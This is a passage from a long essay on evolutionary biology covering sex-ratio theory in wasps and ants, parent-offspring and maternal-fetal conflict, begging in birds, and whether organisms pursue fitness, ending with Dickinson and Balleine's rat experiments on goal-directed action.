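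Fisher's argument predicts equal investment in sons and daughters rather than equal numbers. If a daughter takes twice as much food to raise as a son, a mother can raise two sons on the food needed for one daughter. The population then settles at two males per female. At that ratio, each female has on average twice as many young as each male, and the two sexes receive equal amounts of food in total. *Why put all your eggs in one basket?* describes Fisher's result as the outcome of frequency-dependent selection, meaning that the value of a son depends on how common sons already are.

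A designer who wanted the population to grow would choose more females than males. The generation with 20 males leaves 400 young, while one with 50 males and 50 females leaves 250. Cattle farmers keep few bulls for this reason. We should expect Fisher's ratio if each parent behaves as though it were pursuing its own fitness, not if selection works for the good of the population.

But equal numbers of males and females in mammals are weak evidence for the argument, because fair meiosis would produce about as many sons as daughters anyway, unless a chromosome like the fly's SR distorts the ratio. Wasps, bees and ants provide a better test. Their males hatch from unfertilized eggs, so a mother can determine the sex of each egg by using or withholding the sperm she has stored.

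### When brothers compete for mates

Fisher's argument assumes that the young find mates throughout a large population. In 1967 Hamilton worked out what happens when they mate where they hatched and only the females then leave.

Suppose two unrelated wasps each lay 20 eggs in the same patch, ten sons and ten daughters. Each mother's genes can leave the patch through her own ten daughters and the ten females her sons inseminate, a total of 20 females. If one mother instead lays five sons and 15 daughters, the patch has 15 males and 25 females. Her sons inseminate a third of the females, so her total is 15 + 8.3 = 23.3. She gains because her sons compete less with one another and because some of her extra daughters become their mates.

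Her neighbour gains even more, with a total of 26.7, because the neighbour's ten sons inseminate two-thirds of the females. But most mothers in the population still have a total of 20, so the tendency to lay fewer sons spreads. Once every mother lays five sons, each has a total of 30, and a mother that went back to laying ten would get only 26.7.

The same reasoning works for any number of foundresses, as biologists call the females that lay eggs on a patch. Suppose there are *n* of them, all laying equal numbers of eggs. One lays a proportion *x* of sons and the rest lay a proportion *s*. Her total, for each egg she lays, is

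*W* = (1 − *x*) + [*x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*s*)] × [*n* − *x* − (*n* − 1)*s*]

The first term is her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the matings multiplied by the number of females on the patch. This simplifies to

*W* = 1 − 2*x* + *nx* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*s*)

At a stable ratio, she can't gain by moving away from what the others do. The slope of *W* must therefore be zero when *x* = *s*:

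−2 + (*n* − 1)/(*ns*) = 0, so *s* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

For a single foundress, the formula gives no sons, which in practice means just enough to inseminate her daughters. As the number of foundresses grows, the proportion of sons approaches Fisher's one-half.

The formula needs a small correction for wasps. If a female mates with her brother, her daughters receive copies of her genes from both parents, but her sons have no father and receive copies only from her. Inbreeding therefore makes daughters more valuable to her. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* gives the corrected formula as (*n* − 1)(4*n* − 2)/(2*n*(4*n* − 1)). The table compares both formulas with typical figures for fig wasps from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

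| Foundresses | Sons, simple formula | Sons, corrected for inbreeding | Sons, typical fig wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0% | 0% | about 10% |
| **2** | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| **4** | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| **10** | 45% | 44% | approaching 50% |

### Wasps in flies and figs

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, and its life is close to what Hamilton assumed. As *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* explains, the males can't fly. They emerge first and stay near the host, where they compete for the females. The females have full wings and typically mate once before leaving to find new hosts.

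A lone *Nasonia* female lays just enough sons to fertilize her daughters, and the proportion of sons rises when more females lay on the same patch. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* measured gene activity in the heads of females after they had laid eggs in one of three conditions, which differed in the number of females laying. It found no differences in gene activity linked to the change in sex ratio. A female seems to adjust the ratio with the nervous system she already has. Earlier behavioural studies had identified the cues she uses.

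*Nasonia* females don't use every cue that would help them adjust their sex ratios. Since inbreeding makes daughters more valuable, a female that has mated with her brother should lay a smaller proportion of sons than one that has mated with a stranger. Females lay the same proportion of sons in both cases, probably because they can't tell a brother from a stranger. This is true even with five females on a patch, where theory predicts a larger difference.

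Fig wasps are also convenient because the females die in the fig where they lay their eggs, so researchers can open it and count the mothers. They can also put a chosen number of females into a fig. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* adds that a lone foundress should lay more sons than her daughters need as mates, because the males also have to chew an exit hole. This may explain part of the gap between 0 and 10 per cent in the table. The review also notes a possible weakness in the data. Researchers usually count adults, but the theory is about eggs, and the two sex ratios match only if few larvae die or if both sexes die at similar rates.

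The fit in the table could arise without the wasps counting their rivals, because females lay most of their sons first. When a fig is crowded, each female lays fewer eggs, so a larger share of them are male. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, found this mechanism in five species. When they killed females with ether after one hour of laying, 66 to 70 per cent of the offspring were male, compared with 14 to 21 per cent over a full lifespan.

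Such a rule can match Hamilton's prediction well. Suppose a female always lays ten sons and then only daughters. If she has room for 100 eggs, 10 per cent are sons. If crowding reduces her to 40 eggs, the share rises to 25 per cent, and at 25 eggs it is 40 per cent. These invented brood sizes give the sex ratios typical of fig wasps with one, two and four foundresses, though the female never responds directly to the number of rivals.

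This is compatible with Hamilton's argument, which is about which ratios selection favours, not how a wasp produces them. Selection could have favoured laying sons first because it gives good ratios in figs with different numbers of foundresses. But crowding would raise the proportion of sons in any species that laid sons first, whatever the reason for the habit. The rise is therefore weaker evidence for Hamilton than the close fit suggests. Comparing females that lay the same number of eggs alongside different numbers of rivals would be more informative.

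### Queens against workers

In an ant colony, the queen lays the eggs and the workers feed the young, and they may favour different sex ratios. Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, combined Fisher's argument with Hamilton's theory of kinship to work out which ratio each would favour.

If the queen has mated with one male, all her daughters receive the same genes from their father, so a worker's relatedness is 3/4 to a sister but only 1/4 to a brother. If colonies spend three times as much food on new queens as on males, males are scarce, and a unit of food spent on them produces three times as many descendants as a unit spent on queens. For a worker, food spent on brothers is then worth 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, the same as food spent on sisters, so she gains nothing by changing the ratio. The queen has a relatedness of 1/2 to both sons and daughters,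 so she does best when the colony spends equally on each sex.

The workers should usually win, because they feed the brood from egg to adult and there are often hundreds of them to one queen. Trivers and Hare tested this on 21 species of ants with one queen per nest. They estimated the resources that went into each sex by multiplying the ratio of males to females by the relative dry weight of each. All 21 species put more into females, 3.45 times as much on average. But the ratio varied widely, from 1.57 to 8.88, and dry weight is an imperfect measure of the resources used. In one species, a measurement of energy use suggested that females needed only three-quarters of what their weight implied, which would reduce the ratio from about 3 to 2.25.

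A more telling test came from ants that steal workers from other species. The captured workers raise the brood of an unrelated queen, so they gain nothing by favouring her daughters, and the queen should get the equal ratio she favours. Trivers and Hare found good data for two such species, and the average ratio was 1.00. *Leptothorax curvispinosus* workers raise a brood with a ratio of about 3 in their own nests, but when they are enslaved by *L. duloticus*, the ratio is close to 1.

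The theory predicted a ratio of 1 in solitary bees and wasps, where mothers provide for their own young, and the average for 17 species was 1.07. It did less well with a parasitic bumblebee, whose queen takes over another species' nest and uses its workers. Her offspring should also show a ratio of 1, but Trivers and Hare found about 2. They couldn't compare the parasite with its host properly, because they had weighed the parasite's females in autumn and many of the host's in spring, after hibernation had made them lighter.

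### Could the queen want more daughters too?

Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman objected in 1977 that Trivers and Hare had assumed too much about how ants mate. Joshi and Gadagkar (1985) describe two parts to this objection in *Evolution of sex ratios in social hymenoptera*.

The first was that brothers might compete for mates. If they do, the queen also favours investing more in daughters, so a 3:1 ratio of investment in females to males can't show whether she or the workers are in control. Hamilton's simple formula gives 25 per cent sons when two unrelated mothers share a patch. If males and females take the same resources to raise, this is the same ratio that Trivers and Hare attributed to the workers.

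The second was that queens may mate more than once. If two fathers contribute equally, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while her relatedness to her brothers stays at 1/4, so the workers would favour a ratio of 2. With ten fathers, they would favour only 1.2. Trivers and Hare had suggested that sperm from different males stay in clumps, so most of the sisters in a nest at any one time would be full sisters. According to Joshi and Gadagkar, the sperm didn't clump in the only case anyone had examined carefully.

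The slave-making ants provide some evidence against the first objection. Competition between brothers could explain the whole pattern only if it were common in ordinary ants but rare in the slave-makers. Data from two species can't rule that out.

The second objection suggested a better test. If a queen's number of matings changes the sex ratio her workers favor, but not the one she favors, biologists can compare colonies of the same species whose queens have mated different numbers of times. If the young from all these colonies joined the same mating population, competition between brothers would be a poor explanation for a difference in sex ratio between the colonies.

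In such a population, workers can do best by raising only one sex. Suppose the population gives females 2.5 times as much food as males, so that food given to males produces 2.5 times as many descendants as the same amount given to females. For a worker whose queen mated once, sisters are worth 0.75 and brothers 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, so she should raise only sisters. If the queen mated with two males, sisters are worth 0.5 and brothers still 0.625, so the worker should raise only brothers. The theory therefore predicts split sex ratios, in which some colonies raise only females and others only males, instead of clustering around an average.

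Sundström (1994), in *Sex-ratio bias, relatedness asymmetry and queen mating frequency in ants*, found this pattern in a Finnish population of the ant *Formica truncorum*. Each colony had one queen, which had mated with one or several males. Most colonies specialized in one sex, and those whose queens had mated with several males raised a significantly greater proportion of males.

This left open the possibility that the queens caused the difference by laying different eggs. In *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, Sundström, Chapuisat and Keller (1996) tested this in another species, *Formica exsecta*, by looking at what happened to the eggs. Workers eliminated males and raised new queens instead if their queen had mated once, but not if she had mated several times. The workers were therefore changing the queen's ratio in the colonies where they had the most to gain.

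Later research supports the general prediction, with many exceptions. Bourke (2015) concludes that studies have largely confirmed it for both populations and individual colonies. Meunier, West and Chapuisat combined the results of many studies in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*. They found that workers often bias the ratio in their own favour, but that their control is incomplete and much of the variation between colonies has other causes.

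### The wasps that laid too few sons

Wasps of the genus *Melittobia* were for a long time a problem for Hamilton's theory. A lone female lays about 2 per cent sons, as expected, but a female laying alongside many others also lays about 2 per cent. *Cooperative interactions among females* reports an average of 6.7 foundresses per patch (range 1 to 36) in a natural population of *M. australica*. For seven unrelated foundresses, the corrected formula predicts 41 per cent sons.

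*Inexplicably female biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps* calls this behaviour "scandalous" and rules out one explanation for it. The sons of different mothers would hardly compete if females preferred to mate with their brothers, but the rate of inbreeding matched random mating within each patch. The study also found that females that produced 10 or 20 per cent sons had higher fitness than those that produced the usual proportion, so the wasps would apparently have gained by producing more sons.

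*Development of microsatellite markers and estimation of inbreeding frequency* used genetic markers to estimate that 87 per cent of matings in one Japanese population were between siblings, which would imply only 1.15 mothers per patch. But a count of the females in host cocoons gave a harmonic mean of 2.29, an average that gives more weight to small groups, where most inbreeding happens. One suggested explanation for the mismatch was that the females sharing a cocoon were relatives.

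This would change how many sons each mother should lay. If ten foundresses were genetically identical, it would make no difference to the success of their genes whose sons got the matings, so all ten should lay as few sons as a lone female would. Sisters in a highly inbred population are nearly identical genetically.

Abe, Iritani and colleagues (2021), in *A solution to a sex ratio puzzle in Melittobia wasps*, used field surveys and DNA analysis to identify which females were laying eggs together. According to a summary from Gifu University (2021), females that had settled near their birthplace shared hosts with relatives and produced few sons, regardless of how many mothers shared the host. Females that had travelled far shared hosts with strangers and produced a higher proportion of sons when more mothers shared the host. In a mathematical model that included dispersal and kinship, both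 patterns were close to the best a mother could do.

The wasps don't seem to recognize their relatives directly. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that in laboratory *Melittobia*, which never disperse, it made no difference whether a female laid eggs with sisters or with strangers. The simplest explanation is that a mother responds to how far she has travelled, since her neighbours are probably kin if she has stayed near home and strangers if she has flown a long way. A laboratory wasp that has never left home would then treat strangers as sisters. If the females in the earlier study hadn't dispersed either, this could also explain why they would have done better with more sons.

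The explanation came after the observed sex ratios failed to match the theory, so it deserves less credit than a prediction made in advance. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship*, note that nobody had previously calculated how a mother should respond to both the number of her fellow foundresses and their kinship. They made the calculation after biologists found that sex ratios in another family of wasps depended on both. But the DNA evidence in *Melittobia* is independent of the sex ratios, and the explanation also makes a new, testable prediction that laboratory females allowed to disperse before they lay should produce more sons when they are in a crowd.

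Relatedness may not fully explain the bias toward daughters. In *Sclerodermus* wasps, several females can lay on one host and still produce only 7 per cent sons. *Cooperative interactions among females* proposes that cooperation between mothers can favour a stronger bias than competition between brothers does. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* considers two other possibilities, that females kill one another's young or that a dominant female does most of the breeding. If one mother produced nearly all the males on a host, they would compete mainly with their brothers, as they would if she had laid there alone.

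### What did the agents add to the algebra?

These ratios can be derived without treating organisms as agents. Joshi and Gadagkar followed competing alleles from one generation to the next, and report that several others had already confirmed the ratios of 3 and 1 by rigorous methods. They also used their model to find details that can't be seen through strategic reasoning. For example, when workers are in control, a recessive allele for a certain ratio can sometimes take over a population in which a dominant allele with the same effect would fail.

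But before Joshi and Gadagkar could calculate anything, they had to decide whether an allele affected the sex ratio through the queen that carried it or through the workers. Their equations gave different answers in the two cases and couldn't show which applied to real ants. This choice is hard to overlook when one asks what the queen wants, what the workers want and which of them can get it. A geneticist could have raised the same question without mentioning agents, by asking in whose body the gene acts, but Trivers and Hare compared the interests of queens and workers, and that comparison led them to see why it would be useful to weigh slave-making ants.

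Having several agents to choose from can also make it too easy to explain a result afterwards. If workers lay all the male eggs, Trivers and Hare calculate that the favoured ratio of males to females is 4 to 3 when the laying workers are in control and 1 to 1 when the other workers are. A biologist who could also invoke the queen's preferences, several matings and competition between brothers could explain almost any ratio. The ant evidence is persuasive mainly where the theory fixed the parties' interests before anyone looked at the ratio, as it did for captured workers and for colonies whose queens had mated different numbers of times.

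Thinking about agents also raises the question of what each party can detect. An ant worker hatches after her queen has mated, so she can't have seen how many mates the queen had. She might judge the number from how varied her nestmates are, but only if the offspring of different fathers differ noticeably. In some ant populations, relatedness varies greatly between colonies, yet the workers don't adjust the sex ratio in response. They may be unable to detect the difference, or the queen may prevent them from acting on it by laying few of the fertilized eggs they would need to raise more sisters. Counting the sexes among newly laid eggs and again among adults would help to separate these explanations, because if the queen is in control, the bias should already be present in the eggs.

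## Did strategic reasoning predict conflict between parents and offspring?

When ant workers destroy their mother's sons, they are in conflict with her over what the colony should raise. Two years before he and Hare published their work on ants, Trivers argued that milder conflicts of this kind should be common wherever parents care for their young. Until the 1960s and 1970s, biologists had pictured family life as harmonious, according to *The Evolution of Parental Care*, edited by Royle, Smiseth and Kölliker (2012). Trivers instead considered a mother and one of her young, and asked how much each would want her to save for a future sibling.

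### When should a mother stop giving?

Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one of its young that helps it survive but leaves the parent less able to invest in others. David Haig restates the argument in terms of genes in *Troubled sleep* (2014), a paper on why babies wake at night. A gene in the mother has an even chance of being in each of her young. It therefore gains from further investment as long as the benefit *B* to the present one exceeds the cost *C* to the others. A gene in the young animal itself gets the whole benefit, but has only a one-half chance of being in each full sibling that bears the cost. It gains as long as

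*B* > ½*C*

This is Hamilton's rule applied to taking instead of giving. A mother should stop providing for an offspring when the loss to its siblings exceeds the benefit to it, but the offspring should keep demanding until the loss exceeds twice the benefit.

Suppose another month of milk would raise a calf's chance of surviving by 0.3, but delay the mother's next pregnancy and reduce her expected number of future calves by 0.4. For the mother, the net effect is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so she should wean the calf. The calf's relatedness to future full siblings is 0.5, so for the calf the net effect is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and it should keep trying to suckle. With the same gain in survival, they disagree whenever the loss is between 0.3 and 0.6 future calves. If the future calves will have different fathers, the calf's relatedness to them is only 0.25, and the upper limit rises to 1.2.

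Trivers's argument also implies that the disagreement has a beginning and an end. Suppose the cost stays at 0.4 a month while the benefit of milk halves every month, as the calf learns to graze. Early on, both gain from suckling. The calf's best time to stop comes one month after the mother's if future calves are full siblings, and two months after if they are half siblings. Once the calf's best time to stop has passed, neither gains from more milk.

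The same reasoning applies within a brood. A chick should grab a caterpillar worth 0.3 to itself even if a nestmate would gain 0.4 from it, although their parents would do better to feed the nestmate.

### Alexander's objection

Richard Alexander argued in 1974 that a gene that made offspring take more than the parent's optimum could not spread. An animal with the gene would gain while young, but its own offspring would inherit the habit and leave it with fewer descendants. *Parent offspring conflict and manipulation*, a chapter about his paper, explains that he concluded parents would win such conflicts.

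The penalty Alexander described is real, but it need not stop the gene from spreading. Suppose a mother has one copy, her mate has none, and she bears eight young that would each normally have a one-half chance of surviving. On average, four inherit the gene. Each of these takes extra food, which raises its own chance by 0.3 and lowers its siblings' chances by 0.4 in total. Across all four, this adds 1.2 survivors and removes 1.6, and half of the loss falls on young with the gene. The mother therefore raises 3.6 young instead of 4, as Alexander would expect. But 2.4 of them carry the gene instead of 2, so it becomes 20 per cent more common each generation while it is rare.

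Once every young animal takes extra food, each mother raises only 3.2 offspring. A gene for restraint still can't spread, because each animal that held back would lose 0.3 and its siblings' copies of the gene would gain only 0.2. Selection leaves everyone worse off, as it did with the cooperators and defectors.

Richard Dawkins replied to Alexander in 1976 that the best strategy for a young animal can differ from the best strategy for a parent, even if the same individual is first one and then the other. A gene might lead an animal to demand a lot when young and later refuse such demands from its own offspring. Starting in 1978, Geoff Parker and Mark Macnair used population-genetic models to confirm that genes making offspring demand more than the parent's optimum could spread.

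Alexander could still be right that parents usually win conflicts with their offspring. His critics showed that selection can favour offspring that demand more, but parents may also evolve ways to resist those demands.

### Who gets their way?

We can work out the range of disagreement from the fitness gains, the fitness losses and the relatedness alone. Predicting how much the parent ends up giving also requires knowing who controls the food, what each side can detect, how much begging reduces the offspring's fitness, and which mutations have arisen. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had produced few testable predictions. He hoped newer models, which try to predict the outcome as well as the range, would produce more.

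These models predict different outcomes because they start from different assumptions. One that Parker and Macnair published in 1979 has no stable outcome. When parents respond to begging, selection favours young that exaggerate, which in turn favours parents that ignore begging. Exaggeration then no longer benefits the young, so their begging becomes more modest, and selection again favours parents that respond.

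In scramble models, competition among the young determines who gets fed. The young waste energy competing, and parents provide extra food to limit the waste. The amount they provide settles between the parent's optimum and the offspring's.

In signalling models, the parents control the food and use begging to find out which chicks need it. This works only if begging reduces a chick's fitness. Suppose that loud begging lowers any chick's fitness by 0.1, and that an extra meal raises a hungry chick's fitness by 0.3 but a full chick's by 0.05. Only the hungry chick gains by begging loudly, so its parents can believe it. In these models, parents can give close to the amount that is best for their own fitness.

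Observed outcomes also vary. A turtle embryo can't influence how much yolk its mother puts in the egg, and egg sizes are very close to her optimum. Sex ratios in the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* are closer to the queen's optimum, while those in colonies of the ant *Formica truncorum* with singly mated queens are closer to the workers'. *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care* (2022) points out that for most species nobody knows whose optimum the outcome is closer to, because either side's optimum is difficult to measure.

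### Why a family quarrel is not enough

Rebecca Kilner and Camilla Hinde reviewed the evidence in a chapter of *The Evolution of Parental Care*. They accept that an evolutionary conflict exists only if the best level of investment differs for parent and offspring, and a change from the usual level raises the fitness of one while lowering that of the other. Squawking and fighting are not enough to show such a conflict. When food is short, for example, a fight that kills the weakest chick may benefit the mother.

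Many weaning studies therefore can't settle the matter. *Selfish mothers indeed!* (2015) recorded how often 16 free-ranging dogs came into conflict with their pups over biscuits and meat. Conflict increased from the pups' eighth week to their thirteenth, when it reached 76 per cent for biscuits and 89 per cent for meat. This fits Trivers's argument, but a mother might also share less simply because older pups can find food for themselves. *Mothers Do Not Show Increased Offspring Avoidance and Elevated Corticosterone Levels* (2016) found that rat mothers did not avoid their young more during weaning or have higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone. This doesn't refute Trivers, since a conflict of interests need not make mothers stressed.

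Kilner and Hinde give more weight to studies that measured fitness. Long-term records of wild Soay sheep showed that selection through mothers' lifetime reproductive success favoured larger litters than selection through offspring's success did. In three species of turtle, researchers incubated eggs in the laboratory and found that selection on the young generally favoured larger eggs than selection on the mothers did.

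These differences probably exaggerate the conflict. On Trivers's argument, a young turtle should give its full siblings' losses half the weight of its own, so it should "want" an egg somewhat smaller than the one that gives it the best chance of hatching. The studies still matter because they show that mothers face a trade-off between the success of one offspring and the total success of all their offspring, and there would be no conflict without this trade-off.

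Kölliker, Boos and colleagues (2015), in *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment*, looked for the trade-off in the genes of earwigs, whose mothers care for their young. They selected on females' future reproduction and checked whether the survival, development and growth of the females' current young also changed. They found genetic trade-offs of the kind that conflict requires, but described whether conflict occurs in nature as an open question.

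A more common method in birds is to add or remove chicks and see how the parents fare. *Trade-offs in avian parental care* (2026), a review and meta-analysis, warns that such experiments may alter traits other than parental care, so it is hard to tell what caused a later change in the parents' reproduction.

### Conflict in the womb

Haig (1993), in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy*, extended Trivers's argument to the fetus. Early in pregnancy, fetal cells invade the lining of the womb and remodel the mother's arteries so that they can't constrict. She then can't reduce the nutrients in the blood that reaches the placenta without depriving her own tissues. The placenta can also release hormones into her blood. One of these, human placental lactogen, makes her more resistant to insulin, which would keep her blood sugar high for longer after meals if she didn't respond by producing more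 insulin.

Haig used this contest to explain two disorders. Gestational diabetes develops when the mother can't produce enough insulin to oppose the hormone. In pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, a poorly nourished fetus increases its blood supply by raising resistance in the rest of the mother's circulation.

Haig's account would explain why the placenta makes large amounts of growth-promoting hormones that have little overall effect on the mother. If she and the fetus had the same optimum, a small amount of hormone and a sensitive response would take fewer resources. But the account explains physiology that was already known. It would be more convincing with evidence that extra lactogen benefits the fetus and reduces the mother's later reproduction. Haig also noted that some mothers of heavy, thriving babies develop diabetes later in life, and Kilner and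 Hinde treat these as cases where the offspring won the conflict. But a comparison between different women can't show that the fetus caused both its own good condition and the mother's diabetes.

Genomic imprinting is better evidence, because cooperation would not obviously explain why a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from. Mice are born at 60 per cent of normal size if researchers disable the copy of *Igf2* inherited from the father, and 20 to 30 per cent larger than normal if they disable the copy of *Igf2r* inherited from the mother. *Pregnant Females as Historical Individuals* (2021) calls imprinted genes the strongest evidence for genetic conflict in pregnancy, though they bear most directly on conflict within the fetus. The evidence is less clear for some other imprinted genes.

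The best time for birth may also differ between mother and fetus. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (Furness, 2025) examined about 3.55 million single births in the United States in 2022. Newborn mortality was lowest at birth weights of 3,500 to 3,700 grams and at 39 to 40 weeks of pregnancy, both above the averages of 3,272 grams and 38.45 weeks. Furness suggests that babies would benefit from staying in the womb slightly longer than is best for their mothers.

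The mother and the fetus both seem to influence the timing of birth. Family studies attribute 11 to 35 per cent of the variation in pregnancy length to the fetus's genes and 13 to 23 per cent to the mother's. Among women whose first baby was born very early, those who changed partners were 33 per cent less likely to have another very early birth than those who didn't. This suggests the father's genes matter, presumably through the fetus.

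The mortality figures are weaker evidence. Very early births pull down the average length of pregnancy, and the median of 39 weeks already falls within the safest period. The median weight, 3,300 grams, is still below the safest range, but heavier babies may survive better partly because they tend to come from healthy pregnancies. The figures also don't measure how much another week of pregnancy reduces the number of children a mother can have later.

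Conflict theory has been used to explain pregnancy sickness in at least two ways, one of which has failed a test. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness* (2025), one version holds that mothers feel sickest when an embryo is close to being rejected and signals strongly to prevent it. This predicts more nausea with less viable embryos, which researchers have not observed. Another version holds that fetuses evolved stronger signals over many generations while mothers became less sensitive to them. One likely signal is the protein GDF15, whose expression seems to have increased more than a hundredfold in the lineage of Old World monkeys and apes. The increase is consistent with escalating conflict between mother and fetus, but biologists proposed this explanation after linking the protein to nausea.

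### What begging chicks reveal

By moving chicks between nests, researchers can study a chick's begging separately from the care its own parents would have given. In *Prenatal environmental effects match offspring begging to parental provisioning*, Hinde, Buchanan and Kilner (2009) found that canary chicks begged harder if their own parents fed foster chicks more. Something before hatching, probably substances the mother puts in the egg, seems to prepare chicks for the parents they are likely to have.

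Hinde, Johnstone and Kilner (2010), in *Parent-Offspring Conflict and Coadaptation*, tested what happens when this preparation doesn't match the parents raising the chicks. Each of 21 pairs of canaries raised one brood of its own and one foreign brood. Foreign broods that begged more than the pair's own chicks grew relatively slowly, because they spent energy on begging without getting much more food.

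Kilner and Hinde see this as a conflict that mothers have largely won, though they add that there is no direct evidence that mothers keep provisioning close to their own optimum from one generation to the next. The experiment is equally compatible with cooperation. A mother and chicks with identical interests would also benefit if the chicks knew how much food to expect and didn't waste effort begging for more. Conflict may still help explain why begging is so loud. Noise attracts predators, and if a mother could always trust her chicks, they might need only a small gesture to ask for food.

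Comparisons between species don't settle the question either. More demanding young have more generous parents in mice, earwigs, burying beetles, great tits and canaries, but less generous ones in sheep, macaques and burrower bugs. House sparrows show no relationship. Theorists expect a positive relationship where parents control the food and a negative one where the young do. Kilner and Hinde suggest that the relationship may disappear if control varies between families. Any of these results could therefore fit the theory, so they can test it only if researchers establish beforehand who controls the food.

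A study of more than 400 wild blue tit broods also found no cost of mismatch. Only some of the chicks in each brood had been moved, and *No evidence for sibling or parent offspring coadaptation* reports no difference in weight or survival between them and the unmoved chicks. This is evidence against a close match between parents and their own young in that population, but not against conflict, because their interests can differ even if they have not evolved to match.

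Trivers's point about half siblings allows a more direct test. If chicks care less about future siblings who are likely to have a different father, they should exaggerate their need more in species where this is common. *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* (2017) compared bird species and found no support for an effect of kinship. Begging was less honest in species whose pairs often separate. This could fit Trivers's prediction, but the study gives another possible reason, which is that short-term partners each provide less care, leaving chicks to compete for less food.

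In hihi, a New Zealand songbird, chicks have much less influence over how often their parents feed them if the parents are likely to breed again that year. This fits the parents' half of Trivers's rule, because parents who may have more young lose more by giving to the present ones. To test the chicks' half, researchers could increase the chicks' influence and then count both the surviving chicks and the parents' later young. Trivers's argument predicts that, within the range where parents and chicks disagree, the chicks would gain more than half as much from the extra food as their future full siblings lost, but the parents would have fewer young overall.

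## Does an organism built for fitness want fitness?

Trivers's argument predicts how hard a chick should beg, and the prediction would be the same if the chick felt only hunger. Selection keeps a behaviour because, on average, it helped ancestors reproduce. What an animal seeks depends on its internal mechanisms, which may lead it to pursue something else that usually accompanied reproduction.

Okasha's example of plankton that rise and sink as the light changes comes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 suggested using lamps to check that constant light was their goal. Wright thought the function of this movement was to keep the plankton's oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight, but Okasha thinks the more likely benefit is avoiding predators. If so, plankton in a tank with a lamp and no fish should still sink when the lamp gets brighter, although sinking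 no longer protects them from anything.

Plankton probably can't pursue fitness directly. Suppose that spending the day in deep water cuts an animal's daily risk of death from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. No individual can learn this from experience, because it wouldn't survive the outcome it needed to learn from. But after 30 days, about 74 per cent of the animals that go deep are still alive, against 55 per cent of those that don't, so an inherited response that sends them down at dawn will spread. The response can use any cue that reliably changes at dawn.

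### Executing adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, generalised this point in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). They argued that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection can only preserve mechanisms that gave good results across the situations that ancestors met, so it can't tailor an individual's behaviour to the situation that individual is in.

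Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had already argued from this, in *The Past Explains the Present*, that present conditions are irrelevant to how organisms are now designed. In their view, chance aside, an animal behaves adaptively today only because its surroundings resemble past ones in the respects its mechanisms depend on. The anthropologist Donald Symons took a similar view and stressed how much modern human surroundings differ from ancestral ones.

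The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the claim with food. If our taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Similarly, hedgehogs roll into a ball when threatened, which protects them from many predators but not from cars.

### What behavioural ecologists can reply

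A behavioural ecologist can accept all this and still predict behaviour from fitness. A fig wasp that lays most of her sons first is executing an adaptation, and her sex ratio is also close to the one a fitness maximizer would choose. The ecologist can therefore describe her behaviour as maximizing fitness while explaining it as the execution of an adaptation.

Barrett (2011) is generally hostile to explaining animals in human terms, but in *Beyond the Brain* she allows such language as shorthand. A biologist may write that male frogs call all night because they "want" a mate and "know" that calling attracts females. Barrett calls this mock anthropomorphism if it only means that males that called had more matings than males that didn't. It becomes genuine anthropomorphism if the biologist assumes that the frog has the desire and the knowledge. Evidence that calling attracts females supports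 the claim about matings, but it doesn't show what makes a frog start calling on a particular evening.

The ecologist's method also has the practical advantage of working before anyone has found the mechanism. Trivers and Hare could work out that ant workers should favour a 3 to 1 ratio without knowing how a worker tells a male larva from a female one.

The disagreement is sharper over people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* distinguishes human behavioural ecology from evolutionary psychology in the narrow sense, which looks for inherited cognitive mechanisms that solved our ancestors' recurring problems. Some human behavioural ecologists have treated people as following strategies that maximize inclusive fitness in present conditions. Tooby and Cosmides object that a habit's effect on the number of children people have today does not show whether the habit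 is an adaptation.

They seem to be right about this, but measurements of present fitness can still be useful. Where a species lives much as its ancestors did, the effects on fitness that a biologist measures today are probably the best evidence of what those effects used to be. That similarity is safer to assume for fig wasps than for people in cities.

### How to find out what a rat wants

To find an animal's own goals, experimenters have to separate what it seeks from the things that usually come with it. Anthony Dickinson, whose work with lever-pressing rats is the model for much of this research, proposed two criteria for goal-directed action. The action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome (the goal criterion) and on whether the action causes that outcome (the instrumental criterion).

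In the early 1990s, Dickinson and Bernard Balleine ran a series of experiments on the goal criterion, which went roughly as follows:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose.
2. The experimenters paired sucrose with illness.
3. Some of the rats then tasted sucrose again, and others did not.
4. The rats had another chance to press the lever, but it no longer delivered anything.

Pressing the lever no longer produced sucrose, which is an important part of the design. If it had, a rat might have stopped simply because each press led to a nasty taste. Without sucrose, a rat could press less only because of something it had learned earlier.

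The rats that had tasted sucrose again since the illness pressed less, but those that had not showed no such effect. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat has to taste a food again and discover that it no longer likes it before the dislike can affect what the rat does to get the food. Robert Rescorla, another psychologist, later reported evidence that this step is not always necessary.

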